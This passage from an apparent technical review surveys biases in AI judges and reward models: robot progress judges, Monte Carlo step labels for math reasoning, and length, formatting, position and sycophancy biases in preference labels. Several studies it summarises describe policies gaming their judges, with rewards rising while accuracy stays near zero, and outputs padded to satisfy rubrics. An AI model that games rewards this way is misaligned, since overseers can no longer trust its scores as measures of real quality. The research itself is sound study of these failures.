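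The camera view is another possible cause. The labels in RRM-Bench-1K reflect what happened, even when the view doesn't show it. Hiding the decisive view lowered the average F1 on rises and falls for 24 of 26 judges. On 205 clips with three synchronized cameras, giving GPT-6.1 Sol all three views raised its F1 on falls from 0.348 to 0.514. None of the judges could report that the evidence was insufficient. Most general-purpose models that compared two frames at a time usually answered "rising" even on views that showed nothing of the task, but their prompt forced them to choose between a rise and a fall.

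Researchers could isolate the effect of time-derived labels by training two judges from the same starting model, with the same inputs and the same recordings, which would include stalls and setbacks. One judge would learn from t/T labels and the other from annotators' labels of the task state. Testing several training runs of each judge on executions like those in RRM-Bench-1K would show how much of the bias toward elapsed time comes from the labels.

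Some existing experiments come close to testing this. Nie and colleagues added or removed event comparisons while keeping the recordings the same, but all their judges learned from time-derived labels at some stage. The corrected labels from Zhao and colleagues could substitute for human annotation, but they remain so close to elapsed time that a judge trained on them might turn out much like one trained on time-derived labels.

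The closest comparison is in *Robometer*, which trained the same kind of model in three ways. The first version learned only from t/T labels. The second also learned which of two videos better matched an instruction, and the third added real failures to those comparisons. The paper tested all three on new scenes, including some with robots absent from the training data.

| Training | VOC | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) | Success score minus failure score |
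|---|---|---|---|
| Time-derived labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus video comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The judge with only time-derived labels barely separated successes from failures, but its VOC did not reflect this because it ordered frames nearly as well as the others. A general-purpose model that the developers trained on a separate set of robot failures and corrections showed a similar gap, with a VOC of 0.727 but a τ of only 0.102.

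These results show that time-derived labels alone are a poor basis for telling good attempts from bad ones. They don't establish that the labels cause judges to follow elapsed time, because all three versions used t/T and the later ones also had other training signals. The finished Robometer, which learned from comparisons and failures, still tracked elapsed time more closely than the task on three-quarters of the flawed executions in RRM-Bench-1K.

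### Behavior that people reject

A robot can also finish a task in a way nobody would want. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that judges reward such behavior because they have seen too little of it. They tested three judges: a ReWiND model trained on t/T labels and artificial failures, GVL running on GPT-5, and Dopamine, a vision-language model that other researchers had trained to estimate progress. The tests used real rollouts from RoboArena, where human evaluators had scored several policies on the same task.

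The judges ordered 72–77% of pairs the same way people did on pick-and-place tasks. Agreement fell to the low or mid-60s for pouring and turning objects, and to 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In a separate test, the researchers' own robot was instructed to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges still gave high scores.

Some of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues turned each judge's output into a ranking. They added up its scores over the whole rollout, so a long, slow attempt could get a higher total than a quick one. The lid example doesn't depend on this summing, since the scores kept rising through the collision.

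They then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, videos alone were not enough, but adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt brought a gain of about 10%. To get these scores, the researchers sampled ten sets from GVL and kept those that agreed with the human preference.

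The gains support collecting failures, but the examples came from the same tasks as the tests, so the benefit may be smaller on a new task. The experiment also changed only the prompt of one judge, so it doesn't show what the same failures would do as training data. *Robometer* provides better evidence on that point, since adding failed attempts to training raised τ from 0.54 to 0.64.

### Ranking whole attempts

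Judges do much better when they only have to score the end result. In 28 tasks where some robots got further than others, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt a judge scored highest at the end was the most complete. This was true in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice. The clock-only program can't choose, because it gives every attempt the same final score.

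Final scores also work well for filtering data. When the researchers kept the top 10% of executions by Robometer's final score, all were complete successes, compared with 93% using RoboReward's scores and 47% in a random selection. RoboReward can therefore pick out good recordings even though it misses nearly every setback within them.

Detecting setbacks doesn't guarantee accurate final scores either. To measure false credit, Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed executions, each with a missing effect or a broken constraint, reached the median final score of successful attempts at the same task. Only 3% did under Flora-Rewarder and 9% under Robometer, but half did under VLAC-Cut, the best specialized single-camera judge at detecting falls.

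The same split appears between Robometer's own tests and the newer benchmark. *Robometer* reports an average F1 of 0.81 for recognizing failed attempts across seven tasks, against 0.74 for RoboReward. The much lower 0.214 in RRM-Bench-1K instead measures whether the score falls at the right second. Recognizing failed attempts is enough for a developer who wants to discard bad recordings. Using the score as a reward at every moment also requires correct timing, because a robot that drops a cup should lose credit when it drops it.

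## Step labels inferred from final answers

A similar timing problem arises when AI judges score written reasoning. If a solution goes wrong at step 4, the score should fall at step 4. Training a judge to do this requires a label for every step, but most collections of math problems include only the final answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, got step labels from that answer alone. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it N times. A program then compared the N final answers with the known correct one. If K of them match, the step gets one of two labels:

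soft label = K/N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

If three of the N = 8 answers are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The method is called Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling. Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions this way. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes the method as a way to address the shortage of human step labels.

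The labels are useful. Step rewards from a judge trained on them raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. The same model reached 81.8% when trained with a judge that scored only whole solutions.

### Correct steps and recoverable steps

Wang and colleagues define a good step as one that can lead to the right answer, and they acknowledge that this definition adds noise. The label measures whether one particular completer can still reach the right answer from that step, so developers are mistaken when they read it as showing whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets credit if the completer corrects the mistake, while a correct step can get a zero if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer.

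Suppose the completer has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from some step, and N = 8. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57.

The step has a 57% chance of a positive hard label if it is wrong, and a 43% chance of being marked wrong if it is correct but the problem is hard. The procedure doesn't distinguish these cases, and a larger N reduces one error only by increasing the other.

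| Continuations (N) | Wrong step marked correct | Correct step marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 66% |
| 8 | 57% | 43% |
| 16 | 81% | 19% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Soft labels don't solve the problem either, because with enough samples they settle at 0.10 for both steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* recommends training on the count, K successes in N attempts, instead of treating K/N as the exact probability. This is sensible because one success in eight is compatible with a true chance anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. But it only addresses sampling noise, and even the exact chance of reaching the right final answer doesn't measure whether a step is correct.

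The errors also add up over a solution. Developers often treat the first step labeled zero as the first error and discard everything after it. If a flawless five-step solution had a 10% chance of success at every step, only about 6% of such solutions (0.57^5) would have no step falsely labeled as an error. The share is usually higher for real solutions because the chance of success tends to rise as the answer gets closer.

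Wang and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Their hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N grew, which they attribute to wrong steps getting positive labels. The problems were easy, so the check is only weak evidence of how often correct steps on difficult problems are labeled zero.

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of reasoning about images that uses hard labels with N = 16. Only 3.57% of its 3.17 million steps are marked wrong. They found that positive steps with very few successful continuations are often unreliable and act like flipped labels in training. A judge trained on a tenth of the solutions, chosen for a mix of right and wrong steps and for high success rates on the positive ones, matched a judge trained on all of them.

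### How the errors depend on the completer

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured where the labels go wrong on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. It tested four open models as completers, with eight continuations per step. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch. The paper calls a completer's success rate on these attempts "self-confidence", although it measures ability rather than certainty.

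When a completer rarely solved a problem, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even from correct steps. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved, where it could repair a mistake, but with Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly. The overall noise rate was 51.8% for Qwen and 56.2% for Llama. Because these errors vary with the difficulty of the problem, collecting more labels from the same completer won't average them out.

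Ding and colleagues respond by keeping only problems that the completer solves often enough. They also soften the labels of the steps just before the apparent error, using

adjusted label = min(soft label / self-confidence, 1).

If a completer solves a problem half the time from scratch but only a quarter of the time after a given step, that step's label is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the success rate is still one half after the step, the label is 1, so the step isn't penalized for the completer's general weakness. The noise rate fell to 29.4% for the Qwen model and 19.1% for the Llama model, though some of that drop presumably comes from leaving out hard problems.

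The cleaner labels also produced a better judge. ProcessBench scores judges by an F1 that combines their accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions with their accuracy at recognizing flawless ones. When each judge was trained on 100,000 examples that a larger model had also screened, the method raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8.

Inferring step labels from final answers can't detect a flawed solution that happens to end in the right answer, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. How much this matters depends on how common such solutions are. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a judge from whole-solution labels and replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still marked correct. The judge's F1 fell only from 64.31 to 61.95. Real errors of this kind may do more damage because they are more common on harder problems, where a judge is most needed.

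### Mistakes that a later step repairs

Strong completers often correct earlier mistakes, which inflates the labels of wrong steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to read the continuations that reached the right answer. If a later step explicitly revised or contradicted the step being labeled, the continuation counted as a failure. If two of eight continuations succeed and both do so by fixing the step, its hard label changes from 1 to 0.

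The correction raised the labels' F1 against human labels for solutions from all seven models tested, by between 3.3 and 16.4 percentage points. For the model with the largest gain, F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%, so nearly a third of the corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones.

This check can't fix the labels of correct steps marked wrong, since a failed continuation doesn't show that the earlier step was correct. Xie and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They trained a judge on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed from the judge's score by more than a threshold, and retrained. They repeated this with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The judge could confirm its own mistakes this way. They argue that few wrong labels remain after the first correction, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures above, but the judge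 did improve on errors that people had marked.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo only | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| With repaired mistakes removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| With repeated relabeling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

One example asks for the prime factors of 10,101, and a step in the solution treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37). The judge trained on raw Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. Removing repaired mistakes from the labels lowered the score to 42.6. The gains in choosing final answers are less impressive. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a judge, was right 75.8% of the time.

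### Comparison with human labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared judges trained on Monte Carlo, model-written or human labels.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
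| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. The human labels come from a different set of solutions, which may explain some of their advantage.

Results by difficulty fit the pattern that Ding and colleagues found. On GSM8K, the judge trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the judge trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, its F1 was only 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the judge trained on human labels. It recognized 54.4% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, while the other judge recognized 86.3%, as one would expect if many correct steps on hard problems had been marked wrong.

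Under best-of-8 selection, the same judge ranks first, and the judge trained on human labels ranks below both judges trained on the team's data. The differences are small, though, and all four judges score below the 66.2% from majority voting. This test scores only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a judge for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a judge trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the judge trained on human labels.

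Requiring more continuations to succeed before labeling a step correct can reduce excess credit, but it also hurts performance. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 of the continuations, and results got worse as the threshold rose, probably because stricter thresholds reject more correct steps on hard problems. They got better results by keeping only solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a 72-billion-parameter model placed the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the data, and a judge trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the model's labels.

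### Whether policies inherit the errors

Excess credit matters more than missed credit when a judge selects answers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, show this for a judge that either accepts or rejects each answer. If a share p of the policy's answers is correct and the judge accepts a share α of the wrong ones, then even with unlimited samples and no correct answer rejected, the selected answer is correct with probability

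p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, this is about 68%. If the judge instead accepts no wrong answers but misses some correct ones, the probability approaches 100% with more sampling.

Process judges also fail when used as rewards in reinforcement learning, but these failures can't be blamed on Monte Carlo labeling alone. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition problems using only process judges' scores as the reward. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. One of the judges estimates the chance of success, but another is trained to locate the first error. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found that policies also quickly learned to exploit a judge trained on human step labels.

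Xie and colleagues didn't test their cleaner judge in reinforcement learning. The gains Wang and colleagues report are in final answers, which would improve even if the policy had learned to make mistakes and then repair them. A direct test would be to train policies against two judges that differ only in the step labels they were trained on, then have people check the policies' reasoning.

### When the chance of success is the right target

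For some uses of a judge, Monte Carlo labels measure the right thing. If a search program has two partial solutions and can continue only one, it should pick the one more likely to end in the right answer. A flawed start that the policy can easily repair may be more likely to succeed than a flawless one that leads into a calculation the policy can't finish. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts this likelihood a value model, to distinguish it from a judge of correctness.

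*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a 2024 variant that also rewards each step for the change it makes in the chance of success, as measured with a reference policy. A step that lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.2 is harmful even if it contains no false statement.

In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained one judge to predict both correctness and chance of success, then added the two scores. When it picked from 512 answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to each competition problem, 63.4% of its choices were right, compared with 58.4% for a judge of correctness alone and 60.4% for one trained on Monte Carlo labels alone. It also beat the correctness judge by 3.8 points in a search that scored partial solutions. In a separate test of error detection, the correctness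 judge did better on early steps and the model that predicted chance of success did better on later ones, possibly because an early mistake leaves more time to recover and so lowers the chance of success less.

The two kinds of score should be combined differently across steps. If three steps each have a 0.8 chance of being correct given the steps before them, multiplying gives a 0.51 chance that the whole solution is correct. But if 0.8 is the chance of eventually reaching the answer, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying counts the same risk three times. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best for judges trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum of the scores worked better for judges trained on human or model-written labels.

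The forecast also has to be about the policy that will finish the solution. Before reinforcement learning, the judge that Wang and colleagues trained beat majority voting on competition problems, 37.3% to 35.1%. After the policy trained against a judge of this kind, majority voting did better, 42.3% to 41.1%. They suspect the original judge was too weak to supervise the improved policy. Outdated forecasts could also have contributed, since the labels came from a fixed completer and the policy had changed.

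## Length, format and position in preference labels

Most chatbot requests, unlike math problems, have no answer key, so developers who want to label preference pairs without people usually ask a language model which of two replies is better. The model often picks the longer reply, the one with bulleted lists or the one that comes first, even though nobody instructs it to.

### Length and formatting

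In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared the preferred and rejected replies in several public datasets. Each cell below gives the figure for preferred replies first.

| Dataset | Labeler | Average words | Replies with bold text | Replies with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | Human users | 192 vs. 160 | 7.6% vs. 4.5% | 38.8% vs. 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 vs. 239 | 42.8% vs. 16.8% | 61.7% vs. 50.0% |
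| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 vs. 175 | 3.2% vs. 2.6% | 34.5% vs. 27.9% |

Both people and GPT-4 tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted replies. This tendency is weaker in UltraFeedback than in AlpacaEval, though GPT-4 labeled both. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the UltraFeedback instructions covered specific qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of general preference. But the datasets contain different replies, and a model that writes better answers may also write longer ones, so these comparisons can't separate a bias toward length or formatting from real differences in quality.

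A second experiment isolates the effect of formatting. For each feature, the researchers took 200 replies that had it and removed it from a copy of each. A judge with no preference would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with emojis in 86.8% and the one with a list in 75.8%, counting each tie as half a win.

Formatting can outweigh accuracy in a reward model's scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which two replies explain why leaves change color. One is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the false reply −3.03 and the correct one −3.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a preference of only 50.4% for the false reply.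 A developer who used FsfairX to label this pair would mark the false reply as chosen, and the label usually wouldn't record how close the scores were.

### Rubrics that reward adding more

Some developers give the labeling model a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. A reply's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria it meets. These scores can favor longer replies, as overall verdicts can, even though a checklist sounds more objective.

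*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 rubric items written for 500 prompts. Items that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether a statement is true, or that something unwanted is absent, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical test whose rubrics were written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

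Suppose a medical rubric gives one point for each of nine facts mentioned and one point for avoiding dangerous advice. A reply that mentions all nine facts but recommends a dangerous dose scores 0.9. A safe reply that mentions six of the facts scores 0.7.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what such rubrics reward by editing a model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four domains. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the reward in every domain, by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. In medicine, naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward 32% as much as adding this material did. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and naming an item had no detectable effect in writing or science. Science rubrics often require a derivation, so naming an item isn't enough to satisfy them.

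Policies trained on rubric scores become wordier. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a policy rewarded for covering rubric items wrote medical replies about 2.1 times as long as a policy whose reward also discouraged unnecessary content. The two covered nearly the same share of the items. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading language models compare a trained medical policy with the original model. When given the rubric, these judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%, and rated the trained policy higher on completeness but lower on accuracy, relevance and conciseness. The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible cause, but the experiment included no policy trained on a rebalanced rubric to test this.

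### The order of the two replies

A labeling model's verdict can depend on which reply it reads first. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The table covers the cases where swapping the summaries changed the verdict. Cases not counted in the last two columns fit neither pattern.

| Labeling model | Cases in which order mattered | Chose the first summary both times | Chose the second summary both times |
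|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 |

Other models have the opposite bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OSCAR* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first reply in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. According to research reviewed in *DIAL* (2026), the size of the bias also depends on the task and on how close the two replies are in quality.

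If developers shuffle the order of the replies in each pair, a labeler's preference for the first reply mostly adds random errors. If they always put one model's replies first, the same preference systematically biases the labels toward that model, and a judge trained on them can learn to favor that model's style.

### Labeling in both orders

Developers usually ask the labeling model twice, swapping the order of the replies the second time, so that neither reply gains an advantage from its position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie otherwise. Some developers average the two verdicts instead.

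However, averaging also makes the labels less sensitive to quality. Let x be the quality advantage of reply A over reply B and let b be the labeling model's preference for the first position. Then

P(A wins when shown first) = sigmoid(x + b)

P(A wins when shown second) = sigmoid(x − b).

If a labeling model picks the first of two equally good replies 90% of the time, its position bias b is about 2.2. When reply A is better by x = 1, an unbiased model would pick it 73% of the time. The biased model picks it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, for an average of 60%. A judge that fits this average learns a quality gap of about 0.39 instead of 1.

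Liu and colleagues show that for replies close in quality, averaging shrinks the gap by a factor of

1 − D²,

where D is how often the labeling model picks the first of two equal replies minus how often it picks the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so only 36% of the gap remains. Most real models lose much less. Among 15 that the researchers tested, the median kept 93% of its sensitivity after averaging, though Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

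Recording ties loses data. If the two verdicts are independent, the biased model's verdicts in the example match on only 25% of pairs like this one, compared with 61% for an unbiased model. When the verdicts do match, both models pick the better reply 88% of the time, so the biased model's remaining labels are as accurate as the unbiased model's.

Swapping the replies can't remove a preference unrelated to their order. A labeling model that favors long replies will pick the longer one both times, and its verdict will count as consistent under the rule. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate separate effects for position, for length and for whether a reply comes from the labeling model's own family. Across four datasets, accounting for position cut the error in predicting new verdicts by 14–23%. Length and family made a smaller difference, which varied between datasets.

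Position can also matter when a model grades one reply at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models favor certain places in the list of possible scores, and that the favored place differs between models. Rotating the list removed the bias by design and improved the match with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons. The other four were inconclusive.

### Votes and posting times

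Before labeling by language model became routine, some developers took preference labels from online votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose documentation Stanford last updated in March 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from the forum site Reddit. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so a higher score doesn't prove that a comment is better. The dataset's makers therefore used a pair only if the *later* comment had the higher score, and marked that comment as preferred. (One line in the documentation's selection criteria states the rule the other way around, but the introduction and the description of the data fields both say that the preferred comment came later.)

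The rule is a sensible correction for visibility, but it means that the later comment always wins, except when both were posted in the same second. The first comment on a post can therefore appear only as the rejected reply, and if no later comment outscored it, it doesn't appear at all. The dataset includes posting times, and a judge that saw them could get nearly every label right from those alone. Judges normally see only the text, but later comments might still differ in recognizable ways, for example by responding to points that others have already made.

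The rule also doesn't correct for herding. Reddit displays the scores, and a high score attracts more votes. The documentation warns that the labels may therefore differ from what people would choose if they voted independently.

### Testing judges with rewritten answers

To find out whether judges have learned such cues, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested them on length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one. GPT-4o then rewrote the answer to add more of the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites form a counterfactual pair. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would be less fair, because rewriting can change other things, such as tone, and only one of the two answers would have been rewritten.

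Three people compared the versions in each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, which required technical knowledge, the three were the researchers themselves. Over N pairs, the study defines two measures:

skew = (pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature) / N

miscalibration = (pairs in which the judge disagrees with the human majority) / N.

The ideal skew is people's own skew, not 50%. Even when the judge's skew matches it exactly, the judge and people can disagree on individual pairs. If people prefer the longer answer in 30 of 100 pairs and the judge prefers it in 30 different ones, both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on 60 pairs, so the miscalibration is 60%.

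The researchers tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. These models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models had almost no preference about jargon that people disliked. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features, but was above 50%, worse than chance, for both jargon and vagueness. Some of the miscalibration reflects disagreement among the people, who were more divided about length than about vagueness.

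The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general-purpose models that developers could use to label pairs. The models preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

As noted earlier, lists won 65.5% of the sampled training pairs in which only one reply had one. A Bradley–Terry judge that knew nothing else about the replies would fit this by giving lists a bonus of

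ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64.

With that bonus, a reply without a list would lose to one with a list, even if it were better by 0.5. The same calculation for jargon, which appeared in the chosen reply 54.4% of the time, gives a bonus of 0.18. Both calculations assume the feature is unrelated to quality. If careful writers use more lists, a judge that can also detect careful writing would need a smaller bonus for lists to fit the labels.

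The correlations show the difference between judges and people most clearly. On the rewritten pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of a feature (average correlation −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerated small imbalances in their training labels. That explanation fits jargon, which the labels mildly favored. It is less convincing for length and vagueness, because each had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. The models may have acquired those preferences elsewhere, perhaps from the language models they started from.

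The study provides even less evidence about automatic labels. It describes the training labels as human, but the Skywork collection mixes human and synthetic sources, and the 65.5% figure covers both. The imbalance could come from human taste, labeling models or the methods used to generate the synthetic pairs.

Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence that labels can cause such a bias. A reward model trained on data without lists chose the list version of a reply 51% of the time. When they added pairs that favored lists amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

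### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select training data to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that this sometimes creates a bias in the opposite direction. The study tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. Each had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem. The correct solution came in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477, while the incorrect solution averaged 184.

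| Reward model | Accuracy with the concise solution | Accuracy with the padded solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, and it did well when the correct solution was padded because it favored length. The newer models rejected correct solutions more often once they were padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data. Some of these rejections may be justified, though, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the padding could have introduced mistakes.

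The study also found a kind of position bias that labeling in both orders doesn't address. A reward model scores one reply at a time, so the order of replies can't affect its scores. But when the user's question lists several possible answers, the order of those answers can. When the options appeared in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on math questions changed by 24.3 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the difference was zero. The newer models generally did better when the correct option came first, while the DeBERTa model did better when it came last.

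A third test checked whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable each of 4,800 replies was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. The reward models may favor familiar phrasing, but the correlations could also arise because some language models write better replies, since the test did not control for quality.

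Wording unrelated to the answer's content also affected accuracy. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, the model favored that answer 24–63% of the time.

### When length carries information

A reply may be longer because it explains more, and a judge that ignores length could miss this. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, Fein and colleagues found that the four newer models still tended to score longer replies higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The same models marked down padded math solutions. They may be rewarding useful detail while rejecting filler, or they may still have some of the old length bias on open-ended questions.

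Penalizing length in the score can also lower accuracy on pairs in which the longer reply is better. When Shinoda and colleagues did this with FsfairX, its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on those pairs, but rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs in which the shorter reply was better.

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the list version 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, and their choices differed from the models' on only about 13% of pairs, so much of the 0.64 bonus for lists may reflect something readers want. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data alone can't fully settle whether people prefer a reply because of a feature like length or because of something else they value that accompanies it.

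## Synthetic preference pairs and the traces of their generators

Most of the labels in the previous section came from a person or a model that compared two finished replies. Developers can skip the comparison by producing one reply in a way that should make it better and marking it as the winner before anyone reads it. This method is cheap and gives them some control over how the two replies differ. But the winner and the loser then come from different processes, and a judge may learn to tell the processes apart instead of learning what makes a reply good.

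### A stronger model against a weaker one

In the simplest recipe, a large model and a small model answer the same prompt, and the large model's reply is always labelled as the better one. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this recipe to train a reward model in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. Five versions of the language model LLaMA answered each prompt, and the researchers ranked the replies by the model's size and the number and quality of the example conversations in its instructions.

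This ranking was often wrong, so they filtered the pairs. One filter removed replies with phrases such as "I don't know" and checked length. A pair passed the length check if the chosen reply was longer than the rejected one, or longer than M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the reply lengths. If the replies average 400 characters with a standard deviation of 200, the threshold is 300, so a chosen reply of 250 characters passes only if the rejected one is shorter.

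Without this filter, the reward model matched human preferences on 55.5% of test pairs, worse than always picking the longer reply (59.4%). With the filter, it matched them on 65.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filter prevented a length bias, but a judge can do better than always picking the longer reply and still favor long replies.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a policy can improve by learning from the difference between two replies, even when both are worse than its own. They started with a model that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per reply. After DPO training on pairs in which the chosen reply had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1. When they instead trained the model to imitate the three-heading replies, the average fell to 4.4. The pairs had taught the model to use more headings,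 and a policy could exaggerate any other consistent difference between two generators in the same way, including one that nobody intended.

Developers still use this method. *Olmo 3* (2025), mentioned earlier, combines size-labeled pairs with pairs labeled by a GPT model, and reports that the two kinds improve different skills. Before filtering, the chosen reply in a fifth of the size-labeled pairs was at least 564 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the rejected one.

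### A good reply against a degraded one

A model can also write a good reply and then a deliberately flawed one. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues note in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) that researchers were already training judges in 2023 on replies that language models had been told to write at a specified quality. The pairs of correct and deliberately buggy programs described earlier are a 2026 example.

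Suppose the prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The good reply is:

Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in the refrigerator. It should be cooled within two hours and stored in a sealed container. If it smells sour or feels slimy, it should be thrown away.

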